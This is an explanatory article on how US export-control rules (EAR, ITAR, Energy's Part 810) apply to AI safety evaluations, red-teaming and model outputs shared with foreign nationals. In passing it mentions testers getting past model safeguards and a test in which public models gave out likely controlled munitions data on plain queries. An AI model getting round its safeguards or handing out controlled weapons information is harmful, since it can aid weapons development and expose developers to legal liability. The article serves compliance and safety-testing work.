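# Export licensing for AI safety testing and research with foreign nationals

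## What an export license is and when sharing knowledge requires one

An export license is a government's permission to send something out of the country. In the United States, the requirement covers knowledge as well as goods, and sharing knowledge can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Suppose an American in Washington tests whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, then sends the results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, California. If the results contain information that the government controls, the message counts as an export to Britain, and the sender may need a license first. Lawyers call this a deemed export. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives this example and a simpler one, in which an American and a Canadian talk in a Manhattan office. Defense contractors, chip makers and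 universities have worked under the rule for decades.

AI companies run into the licensing requirement mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, including whether it could help cause serious harm. In the biological tests that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, specialists ask the model short questions to see what it knows, give it multi-step tasks, and hold long conversations with it to find out whether it would make an attacker more skillful. Red-teamers play the attacker and record how easily they get around the safeguards. Few people have the expertise to do this well, and many of them are Canadian, British or from the European Union. The companies therefore bring in outside firms such as Deloitte and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Getting an export authorization can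 take a month or more, while competition pushes the companies to finish an evaluation in weeks.

### Two sets of rules

Two federal departments handle most US export licensing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The EAR's term for controlled know-how is "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The ITAR's term is "technical data", the information needed to design, make or operate a military item.

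According to Bloomfield and colleagues, in biology the EAR cover proprietary information about producing listed pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR cover agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and related data. A single test report could contain both kinds of information.

The two regimes start from opposite defaults. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* brings almost everything in the United States, and everything of US origin anywhere, under the EAR. But an item that is "subject to the EAR" needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one for that item, destination, recipient or use. Under the ITAR, an exporter must get DDTC's approval before exporting any defense article, including technical data, unless an exemption applies. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions*, the ITAR's general part,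 an item's intended use after export, civilian or military, does not by itself decide whether the ITAR cover it. A safety tester's good intentions therefore do not by themselves take munitions data out of the ITAR.

Anyone unsure which regime applies can ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination without registering first. DDTC gives a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If it has not made a final determination after 45 days, the applicant may ask it to expedite the request. That is slow for an evaluation that has to finish in weeks. Nuclear information can fall outside both regimes, because the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their own export rules under the Atomic Energy Act. A company that tests its model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one program may have to deal with all of these agencies.

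The word "license" has a narrow meaning in both the BIS rules and the ITAR. BIS defines a license as an authorization that the bureau itself issues for an export or other regulated activity. It distinguishes this from a license exception, a standing permission that an exporter may use without applying if the stated conditions are met. The ITAR defines a license as "a document bearing the word 'license'" and calls the standing permission an exemption. Under both sets of rules, an exporter who relies on a standing permission must judge whether the conditions are met and is responsible if that judgment is wrong.

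### Foreign persons, releases and deemed exports

Three definitions decide whether a conversation is an export. They match closely across the two regimes, and the differences are easy to miss.

BIS defines a foreign person as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3), a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. The ITAR definition, in *Foreign person* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations), omits the word "citizen" but has the same effect, because it uses the same statute, which counts citizens as protected individuals. An engineer who has spent ten years in California on an H-1B work visa is therefore a foreign person, while someone who received asylum last month is not.

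Organizations can be foreign persons too. The category includes foreign governments and their agencies, international bodies, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute is therefore a foreign person, regardless of its staff's nationalities.

It is hard to say how many people in AI laboratories this describes. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure must overstate the share of foreign persons, since it includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. The companies publish no figures of their own, but they do have to consider the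 question for each worker they sponsor for an H-1B visa. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) explains that the employer certifies on the petition either that no export license is needed or that it will get one before giving the worker access to the controlled technology.

Under BIS's section 734.15, a release happens in two main ways. Either a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection "reveals" technology or source code, or someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad. Section 120.56 of the ITAR includes the same two ways for technical data. A phone call, a shared screen, or a printout that a visitor reads on a desk can each be a release. An inspection must reveal controlled information to count, so a foreign colleague who only walks past a closed laptop does not trigger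 a release.

The EAR and the ITAR both have specific rules for sharing passwords and decryption keys, but the rules differ. Under the EAR, a person needs authorization to share a password only if they have "knowledge" that doing so would result in an unauthorized release. The ITAR have no knowledge condition, and giving a foreign person a key to encrypted technical data needs authorization if the key "can cause or enable" access to the readable version. An administrator who gives a whole project team access to an encrypted folder without checking who is on the team could therefore comply with the EAR but violate the ITAR.

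One sentence in the EAR definition fits model testing fairly well, though it wasn't written with AI in mind. It requires authorization for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". A release usually involves two people, but a Canadian tester working alone in San Francisco who prompts a model until it produces controlled information may have caused a release to herself. Just Security makes a similar point about laboratories, that an evaluation before deployment could release controlled information to whoever runs it. Whether a model's output can be controlled technology at all is a separate and harder question.

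Under the EAR, a deemed export is "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, does not count, so giving a compiled program to a foreign colleague in Palo Alto is not a deemed export, although sending the same program to London would be an ordinary export. The ITAR's equivalent rule, in section 120.50, covers technical data. That section also treats performing a defense service for a foreign person's benefit, in the United States or elsewhere, as an export, so assistance can need approval, just as documents can.

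These EAR definitions are as of August 2026. In November, BIS amended the same two parts of the regulations again through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's announced subjects are overseas data centers, advanced chips and the formal repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports. They don't include conversations between colleagues, but anyone who relies on the exact wording of the definitions should check the amended text.

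### A researcher with two nationalities

Treating a release as an export to a country requires deciding which country. For the British colleague with one passport and no residence rights elsewhere, it is Britain under both regimes, but for many researchers the country is harder to determine.

Consider a researcher in San Francisco on a work visa who was born an Iranian citizen, later became British, and has kept both citizenships. The EAR assign her to her "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", which is Britain. The ITAR assign her to every country in which she "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", which means both Iran and Britain. The next table shows how some changes of status would affect her.

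| Her status | Export under the EAR to | Export under the ITAR to |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian by birth, later British, holds both | Britain | Iran and Britain |
| Gives up Iranian citizenship | Britain | Iran and Britain |
| Then becomes a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | Iran, Britain and Canada |
| Then becomes a permanent resident of the United States | No deemed export | No deemed export |

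Under the EAR, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state "as a general policy" that the last citizenship or permanent residence a person obtained governs. An Iranian who later became a British citizen would therefore be treated as British, while the reverse order would make her Iranian for licensing purposes. Under the ITAR, the order is irrelevant, and past citizenships always count, though past permanent residence does not. Neither text mentions place of birth, which matters only if it gave the person citizenship.

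The two rules differ widely in practice. The State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for countries on its proscribed list, which includes Iran and China. Our researcher could lawfully hear a great deal of dual-use information yet have no realistic prospect of a license for the munitions data her team discusses. Short accounts tend to obscure this difference. Bloomfield and colleagues write of a person's "country of nationality", and Upadhyay of the "country of citizenship", as if each person had only one. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a page for the university's own staff, sets out both rules in full and would be a better model for a laboratory to copy.

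### Colleagues abroad and encrypted files

The same logic applies to information overseas. Suppose the American laboratory lawfully sends a controlled report to an evaluation firm in London, and a Brazilian employee reads it there. Under the EAR, releasing controlled information in one foreign country to a citizen of another is a deemed reexport, so this counts as a reexport to Brazil.

BIS softens this in section 734.20, which lists releases that are not deemed reexports. All of them require that the London firm was entitled to receive the information. The release is not a deemed reexport if the firm knows that the information could have gone from the United States to the employee's most recent country under a license exception or with no license. It is also not one if the employee is a permanent and regular member of staff, is a national *exclusively* of countries in Country Group A:5 (a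 list of close US partners), and reads the material in one of those countries or in the United States. The British-Iranian researcher would fail the second test because Iran is not in A:5, but she might pass the first, which depends only on her most recent country. For other permanent staff, the firm can rely on a security clearance from its own government or on its own program of safeguards: a non-disclosure agreement, a security plan, records, and screening for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo.

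The ITAR are stricter about onward disclosure. Part 125, which Lexaris reproduces, forbids passing authorized technical data to a national of another country without DDTC's prior written approval. Even a release to a British citizen in Britain counts as a "retransfer" and needs the same approval. Section 126.18 exempts some employees abroad, relying on clearances and contacts much as the Commerce rule does. Both regimes thus have a way for a foreign firm's staff to be judged by their actual ties rather than their passports, yet, oddly, the basic deemed-export rule for someone in California depends only on citizenship and residence. Just Security argues that contacts and conduct should count for more in American laboratories as well.

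Encryption affects how information may be sent more than who may read it. Under both regimes, sending or storing an encrypted file is not an export if the contents are unclassified, the encryption is end-to-end, and it meets a federal technical standard or a comparable one. End-to-end means that the data stay unreadable from sender to recipient and that no third party receives the means of decryption, so a cloud service that holds the keys does not qualify. The EAR also require that the file not be intentionally stored in an arms-embargoed country.

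The ITAR version, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is stricter. Nobody may intentionally send the file to a person in a proscribed country, or send it from one, and the recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone who already has authorization. A laboratory can thus keep encrypted test reports on a server in Ireland. But the rule does not cover the British colleague in Palo Alto reading a decrypted report, which is a release like any other.

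### Four questions

Any case of this kind turns on four questions, and the message from Washington to Palo Alto can serve to show how they work.

1. *Is the information controlled?* If the results hold no technology or technical data in the legal sense, the deemed-export rule does not apply. Much depends on what the prompts, outputs and reports contain. BIS can also control something new by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it told Anthropic that giving any foreign person two of its models required a license, an order that the Commerce Department lifted 18 days later.
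2. *Has someone released it?* Here, yes, once the colleague reads the message.
3. *To whom?* To a foreign person, unless the colleague has a green card or protected status. The regime that covers the information then fixes the country or countries.
4. *Does an exclusion or a permission apply?* Published information and fundamental research fall outside the controls if they meet set conditions, which confidential test results generally do not. Failing that, the sender needs a license, or a rule under which none is necessary.

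For the British colleague, the fourth answer depends heavily on the department. The EAR require no license to send certain biological technology to Britain and the other members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. If the results contain only that technology, the message is still an export, but the sender does not need a license. If they contain ITAR technical data about a biological agent, the sender needs DDTC's approval, because the ITAR exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia do not cover such information, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out.

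AI is unusual in that a laboratory may have to let someone see information before it can classify it. An aerospace company can classify a drawing before deciding who may see it. But a tester learns what a model will produce by running the test, and Just Security notes that a laboratory cannot always know in advance whether an output will fall under the Commerce Department's export rules or the State Department's.

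### Penalties

Upadhyay puts the maximum civil penalty per violation at roughly $374,000 under the EAR and a little over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Either maximum can rise to twice the value of the transaction if that is more, but a test report passed between colleagues usually has no price, so the fixed amounts usually apply. Each unlicensed release can be a separate violation, so several messages in a chat channel could bring several penalties. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The government can also take away a company's right to export.

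Boeing paid $51 million to settle charges that included unauthorized transfers of technical data to foreign persons. Upadhyay lists two other cases, against Seagate and Cadence, which concerned shipments and sales of products. None of the three involved an AI evaluation.

Only willful violations carry prison or criminal fines. Civil liability is strict, so the agency must show only that a release took place without the required authorization, not that anyone intended to break the rules or knew about them. A federal appeals court accepted that reading of the Commerce Department's powers under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Suppose the tester in Washington asked the colleague about her status, and she replied in good faith that she had a green card when her application was still pending. The tester has committed no crime, but the release may still be a civil violation.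 The agency would count the tester's question in the tester's favor when setting the penalty.

Strict liability applies unless a rule requires a particular state of mind, as the EAR's rule on passwords does. Even then, ignorance is a weak defense, because BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability and may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard of facts" or "willful avoidance" of them.

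## Which prompts, outputs and test reports are controlled

An evaluation uses questions, an answer key and prompts, and it produces transcripts of the model's outputs, graders' reports and engineers' notes on what to fix in the safeguards. Export law has no category for any of these documents. Whether a transcript needs a license depends on whether it contains "technology" as the EAR defines it or "technical data" as the ITAR defines it.

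File format does not affect whether information is controlled. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives the example of a training dataset, which may be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of a system on the Munitions List. The same would be true of a bank of test questions built on those specifications. Who or what produced the information probably does not matter either. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that neither department's definition depends on whether an engineer wrote the information, someone photocopied it from a blueprint, or a model composed it.

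### The "required" test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 772* of the EAR defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for any one of a list of narrower tasks, such as installing, repairing or overhauling it. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to pilot production. "Production" covers every stage of making the item, including inspection and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. BIS has long taken that "and" literally, so information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities, unless a control entry names some of them separately.

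These terms, such as "overhaul", come from engineering and fit machine tools better than microbes. The main entry for biology covers only development and production.

The control entries generally cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list. Without this limit, the definition of technology would cover most of science, because almost everything a biologist knows is necessary for producing something.

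BIS illustrates "required" technology with an imaginary product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz with production methods A, B and C, but can reach 400 MHz by adding D and E. The manufacturer needs all five methods to reach 400 MHz, but only D and E are "required" technology.

Entries for pathogens set no technical threshold comparable to a clock speed. BIS explains in a note that, where an entry has no such threshold, the item's characteristics and functions have their ordinary dictionary meaning. It gives the example of military aircraft, for which any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts, "regardless of significance". By the same reasoning, sterile technique, cell culture and the theory of how viruses replicate resemble methods A, B and C, because vaccine plants and teaching laboratories also rely on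 them. Details peculiar to producing one listed virus resemble D and E. General science therefore usually falls outside the controls, even in a conversation about a dangerous organism.

However, "regardless of significance" means that even a minor detail can meet the test. BIS also notes that different products may share "required" technology, so a detail can be controlled even if it would also help to make something harmless. Information that meets the first definition but matches no entry on the control list is designated EAR99, and sharing it rarely requires a license unless an embargoed country or a forbidden end use is involved.

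The ITAR have no comparable definition of "required", though they exclude general scientific principles, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. A tester can therefore clear a passage about a military agent under the EAR's test, but the ITAR may still control it.

### One evaluation, document by document

Take a biological evaluation at a laboratory in San Francisco, with an American lead, a Canadian researcher and an outside testing firm.

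A test question usually contains less technical information than its answer. The exception is a question that sets out an unfinished procedure and asks what is wrong with it, because it discloses the procedure to anyone who reads it. An answer key that specialists wrote from unpublished knowledge may be the most sensitive document in the evaluation, and it exists before anyone has run the model.

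Bloomfield and colleagues say an export may occur when a Canadian designs prompts to elicit instructions for making ricin. While she writes from her own knowledge, nobody releases anything to her. The release happens when the model replies with something controlled. If her American lead instead gives her prompts that already contain controlled details, the release happens before the model is involved. In another of their examples, an American evaluator sends a British employee of the laboratory a testing protocol that reveals how to weaponize a biological agent. That protocol could be ITAR technical data regardless of how the model later responds to it.

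Model outputs that are refusals or textbook explanations raise no difficulty, but wrong answers do. A recipe that doesn't work is hardly information "necessary" for production. However, the definitions don't address an answer that is right in nine steps and wrong in the tenth. A specialist may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct without laboratory work that no one should do. A cautious laboratory would treat a plausible answer as controlled until it had reason to think otherwise.

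Some evaluators ask the model to engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones, a method Bloomfield and colleagues mention in describing Anthropic's tests. Information on producing an unlisted organism is not "required" for a listed one unless it includes details peculiar to the listed one. A well-chosen stand-in can therefore keep most of a test outside the control entries, but it gives weaker evidence about the real danger.

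A transcript contains both prompts and outputs, and if any passage in it is controlled, sharing the file counts as a release of that passage. Redacting the passage first solves this, if the person who redacts it has permission to see it.

Graded reports vary the most in whether they are controlled. A statement that the model answered 71 of 100 questions correctly contains no information about how to make anything. But a grader who explains why the other 29 answers failed and gives the correct answers may add controlled information that the model never produced.

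Notes on fixing safeguards divide in a similar way. An account of how testers got past a filter describes the filter, not a pathogen. The control list has no general entry for AI models because BIS abandoned the one it had planned for model weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. But engineers train and check a filter on examples of what it should block, which are often the same prompts and outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that work on such fixes can therefore involve controlled transfers.

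### Control entries by field

Each entry on the Commerce Department's list has a five-character code. The first digit is the category, and the letter is the kind of item. Category 1 includes chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and category 4 is computers. D is software and E is technology. The Commerce entries below follow the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* as of August 2026.

| Field | Entry | What the entry covers | Department |
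|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1E001 | Developing or producing listed pathogens, toxins and genetic elements | Commerce |
| Chemistry | 1E001 | Developing or producing listed precursor chemicals | Commerce |
| Chemistry | 1E350 | Facilities designed or intended to produce those precursors | Commerce |
| Chemistry | 1E355 | Producing four toxic chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Commerce |
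| Both | 1E351 | Disposing of listed chemicals or microbiological materials | Commerce |
| Military chemistry and biology | 1E607 | Developing, producing, operating or maintaining the military items left to Commerce | Commerce |
| Cyber intrusion | 4A005, 4D004 | Systems and software for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software | Commerce |
| Cyber intrusion | 4E001 | Technology for those systems and for developing intrusion software | Commerce |
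| Military agents | Munitions List, Category XIV(m) | Technical data directly related to military chemical and biological agents and associated equipment | State |
| Nuclear | Part 810 | Technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities | Energy |

In biology, who needs a license depends on the toxin or organism. Before December 2023, the technology entries for pathogens and toxins were under CB Column 1, which requires a license for every destination (Federal Register, 2023). Most of that technology is now under CB Column 2, which does not require a license for members of the Australia Group, including India, Mexico, South Korea, Canada and Britain. Technology for two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, remains under Column 1 (Federal Register, 2024). The Canadian in San Francisco could therefore receive controlled production technology for Nipah virus without a license, but not the equivalent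 for ricin. A laboratory that cleared all its Australia Group nationals for "biology" would miss the license requirement for ricin and saxitoxin technology.

The chemical entries cover more technology whenever BIS adds to the list of chemicals they depend on. When BIS added 24 precursors to that list, technology about them came under 1E001, 1E350 and 1E351 without any amendment to those entries, according to a notice on GovInfo. An old test report can therefore become controlled after it is written. For the four chemicals in 1E355, the chemical-weapons control requires a license only for countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, other than Israel and Taiwan.

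Cyber evaluations raise different problems, partly because their output is often source code, which the deemed-export rule also covers. Entries 4A005 and 4D004 cover tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, which is roughly software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. Testers often build a harness that has a model write and try exploits automatically, and such a harness comes close to the entries' description of a system for "generation".

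BIS exempted vulnerability disclosure from the technology entry after security researchers objected to an earlier draft. The term covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analyzing it with them. The exemption fits when a model finds a bug and the laboratory sends a write-up to the software's maintainer. It fits much less well when the laboratory sends the same write-up to a foreign contractor who only grades the model's skill. Tests of whether a model can break encryption may fall under separate entries in Category 5.

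Category XIV(m) of the State Department's Munitions List covers more than weapons data. It includes data on equipment for detecting chemical and biological agents if the equipment contains algorithms, reagents or spectral databases developed under a Defense Department contract, so a purely defensive project can generate technical data. Other categories, which cover data on ammunition, missiles, explosives and military electronics, matter if an evaluation extends to conventional weapons.

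A report that discusses both ordinary production equipment and a military agent has to be reviewed passage by passage under both the EAR and the ITAR, because its main subject doesn't determine the classification of the whole report. BIS notes that technology for an EAR-controlled aircraft part stays under the EAR even if the part goes into a Munitions List aircraft, and that ITAR data on a component stays under the ITAR even if a factory makes the component with EAR-controlled equipment.

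### Nuclear questions and Part 810

Commerce controls technology for many dual-use goods with nuclear applications, for example under entry 1E201. Under the control list, the Energy Department regulates technology for lithium isotope separation through Part 810 of its regulations.

Part 810 governs unclassified nuclear technology and assistance that Americans provide to foreign nuclear programs, including technology for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Its general authorization allows many transfers to countries on a published list without an application. Anything else needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy.

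Under these rules, giving covered technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a transfer to that person's country. Permanent residents and protected individuals are treated as Americans, much as they are under the EAR. For ordinary reactor technology, the general authorization would usually cover a British engineer but would not cover a Chinese engineer. The most sensitive subjects, including enrichment and reprocessing, need specific authorization for every country. An evaluation for weapons risk is likely to cover those subjects, so British nationality is less of an advantage here than in biology.

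The rules on nuclear weapon design are stricter still. The Atomic Energy Act treats design information as classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it, and an ordinary export license cannot authorize sharing it.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, tested whether publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers produce controlled information. Just Security's article on model outputs reports the results. The testers asked the models about defense articles in several categories of the Munitions List. An ITAR expert who had previously analyzed for DDTC whether particular items belonged under the ITAR helped assess whether the answers would likely qualify as technical data.

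Every model produced such information in at least one category. The testers used plain queries and did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user could presumably have obtained more. Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers got past safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time.

The institute presents the result as a proof of concept. It shows that each model could produce the information, but not how often or across how much of the Munitions List. Nobody built anything from the answers, so their accuracy is unverified, and accuracy bears on whether they were technical data. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving others a guide to evading the rules. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the expert's judgment or find out whether the same details were already public, in which case the exclusion for public information might apply.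 The expert's view also doesn't bind DDTC. Models have become much more capable since the test, and companies have changed their safeguards, so a new test could give a stronger or weaker result. Still, models from all four developers produced such material without any tricks, which is enough to rule out the assumption that public models never do.

### Who is the exporter of an output

Just Security argues that if a model gives controlled information to a foreign user, any liability for an unlicensed export falls on the company that built and deployed the model. The argument covers only closed models, which users reach through the company's own service, and it depends on four premises.

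*An output can be controlled information.* In June 2026, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the EAR's phrase "information necessary" arguably covers model outputs, including ones that would help with cyberattacks. This seems right, but an output must also meet the "required" test and match an entry before the list-based controls apply. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment likely protects text generated using language models as a tool. If courts agreed, the government might be unable to restrict an output even if it met the definition of technology.

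*Delivering the output is an export.* The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that an individual output is obviously released once a user has it. The essay also develops Rozenshtein's doubt that remote use of a model is itself an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. This is a strong objection to controls on access to a model, but a weak one to liability for a particular controlled answer that a foreign user has read.

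A user in China who prompts an American model is the recipient, not the exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The Canadian tester in San Francisco is a harder case, because she is in the United States and may be causing a release to herself. She could be responsible for what she elicits, alongside the company or instead of it.

*The company determines and controls the export.* The EAR define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR use the word without defining it. Just Security argues that the company has this authority, even if its control is imperfect, because it chooses the safeguards, screens the users and decides who gets access. Because civil liability is strict, a user's jailbreak would not automatically free the company from responsibility.

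This last premise is the weakest. The definition is worded for sending things out of the country, which fits poorly when the model, the tester and the company are all in California. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that the rules developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item between two parties, whereas a model is a service that anyone can call at any time. A model can also be compared to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the EAR. If an engineer rents a server and designs a missile part on it, the design is the engineer's work, and it would be odd to call the server's owner the exporter. A defender of Just Security's view can reply that the engineer brought the knowledge to the server, while a model's user may bring only a question. That difference seems decisive when the model supplies the controlled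 details, but much less so when the user supplies them and the model only edits them.

For the public product, the company is a more plausible exporter than anyone else, but neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on outputs when Just Security's article appeared. When an outside firm runs an evaluation, control is divided because the company provides the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and the firm chooses the testers. A contract can assign responsibility for checking the testers' status, but it cannot bind either agency on who is liable.

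Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the theory also gives companies a reason to test, since a company liable for its public model's outputs to foreigners should want to know beforehand what those outputs will be. But the same theory makes testing legally risky when the testers are foreign nationals.

### Why a model cannot classify its own outputs

Just Security gives several reasons why a model can't reliably check each of its answers and withhold the controlled ones. Classification normally takes an expert hours of comparing technical details with regulatory criteria. Whether an answer needs a license also depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. The model would have to rely on what users tell it and where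 they appear to be, and users can lie about both. It would also have to determine whether the information already appears in a publication that qualifies for an exclusion, or whether the answer combines scattered public facts into something new.

Existing filters don't reliably screen for controlled information because developers built them to stop dangerous requests, which are a different category. A filter may block a request for bomb-making instructions but pass a routine engineering question about a radar component on the Munitions List, especially if the user presents it as a request for help with code. Blocking every subject covered by the two control lists would make the model unusable for much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and ordinary research, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face no comparable restriction.

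Better models will probably remove the first of these obstacles, since models have improved quickly at work like checking technical text against a regulation. But greater skill won't reveal a user's citizenship, and a model's opinion has no legal standing. Only the agencies can give an official answer, and a company that relied on its model's mistaken answer would still be strictly liable.

Inside a laboratory, the problem is smaller. The company knows who its testers are and can record their status, so an automated check would need to assess only the content. It could hold back doubtful answers until a US person had reviewed them. The check has to run before the tester sees the answer, because if someone classifies the transcript the next morning, any release has already happened.

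## When published information and fundamental research are exempt

Information that matches a control entry can still be free to share. The EAR and the ITAR both exclude the results of open research. They also exclude information the public can already obtain, since controlling it would achieve little. Unlike a license exception, an exclusion puts information that meets its conditions outside the regulations altogether, so the holder does not have to ask about the recipient's nationality. Sanctions law is separate, and Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country may need a license.

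### Published information under the EAR

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences or public websites. The rule also covers some work that is not public yet. A researcher can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors, conference organizers or people doing fundamental research, if she intends it to become public once accepted.

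Nobody has to approve the publication first. When BIS rewrote the definition of "published" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR, despite one commenter's objection that internet posting is a "loophole" because a site may be obscure and stay up only briefly. Certain encryption software, and files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm, remain subject to the EAR even when published.

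According to BIS's frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the 2016 rule, a conference is open if all technically qualified people may apply and attendees may take notes, even if the organizers choose among applicants on merit. A closed workshop on model safety that forbids notes would not count. The FAQ also treats a thesis as published if it is on the shelves of the university library, but not if it is in a department's filing cabinet. A non-disclosure agreement counts as a restriction for this purpose, but copyright does not. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* notes that a person bound by a non-disclosure agreement cannot make EAR information public.

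### Fundamental research under the EAR

Section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts results even before they are published if they meet three conditions. The work must be research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Each result must also be "intended to be published", which requires that the researchers be free to publish it without restriction.

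If all three conditions hold, a professor can describe unpublished results to a visiting Chinese scientist without a license. BIS gives this example and adds that the professor should assume someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, though the facts can rebut the presumption. The definition also covers research at company laboratories, as BIS's *How do export controls impact universities?* points out.

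A sponsor may review a paper before publication, without ending the exclusion, to check that it does not disclose the sponsor's own proprietary information or compromise a patent. But the research is no longer fundamental if the sponsor will also consider whether to keep the results themselves as trade secrets. This is true even if the sponsor would need the researcher's cooperation to withhold the results, and even if it never withholds any. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* says that a ban on foreign participants has the same effect, as do "side deals", in which a researcher promises a sponsor secrecy outside the university's contract.

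Delaying publication is less serious. BIS's draft required that researchers be free to publish without delay, but BIS dropped the requirement after a commenter pointed out that papers are delayed for many reasons unrelated to their content. The exclusion also applies again once all restrictions on publication have expired or the sponsor has removed them.

### Results and inputs

The research exclusion covers a project's results, but controlled information supplied to the project stays controlled. If a company gives a university proprietary production data on condition of secrecy, the university may need a license before a foreign student sees the data, even if the student's own findings are exempt. If the agreement lets the university publish the data, the transfer is not subject to the EAR.

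These exemptions never cover physical materials. BIS describes a joint project between a British and an American university on vectors for Marburg virus, with no limits on publication. The universities can discuss methods and findings without a license, but they need one to send virus samples to Britain.

The line between input and result is less clear in model testing. An answer key or an unpublished protocol that an AI company hands to a university is an input. A transcript that the university's researchers obtain with their own prompts looks more like a result, since it arises during their research, even though the company supplied the model. BIS's 2016 examples do not cover this case.

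### The ITAR's narrower rule

The EAR gives a non-exhaustive list of ways to publish information, but section 120.34 of the ITAR defines "public domain" by a closed list of channels. The table lists the main differences.

| Question | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Does posting on an open website count? | Yes | The list does not name it |
| Does an open conference count? | Yes, in any country | Only in the United States |
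| Does sending a draft to a journal count? | Yes, if the author intends publication | The list does not name it |
| Must the government approve a release? | No | Yes for technical data, in the State Department's view |
| Who can do fundamental research? | Any institution, including a company | Accredited US institutions of higher learning |

University offices interpret the list differently. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls, although the regulation does not mention websites. The closest item on the list is public release "in any form", which the responsible government agency must approve. A laboratory that relied on the Washington page for munitions data would be taking a risk.

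In a proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department said that anyone who wants to publish technical data needs authorization first, and that data posted without it remain technical data. The department described this as a restatement of existing law. Export Law Blog (2015) called it a Catch-22, because the exclusion for public information would then not apply to information that is already public. The proposal would have penalized people who passed on such data only if they knew the release was unauthorized. The department did not adopt its new definition when BIS adopted its own in 2016, and section 120.34 still has the old list. But if the department's view of existing law is right, a model that repeats a missile manual from a public website may be producing technical data.

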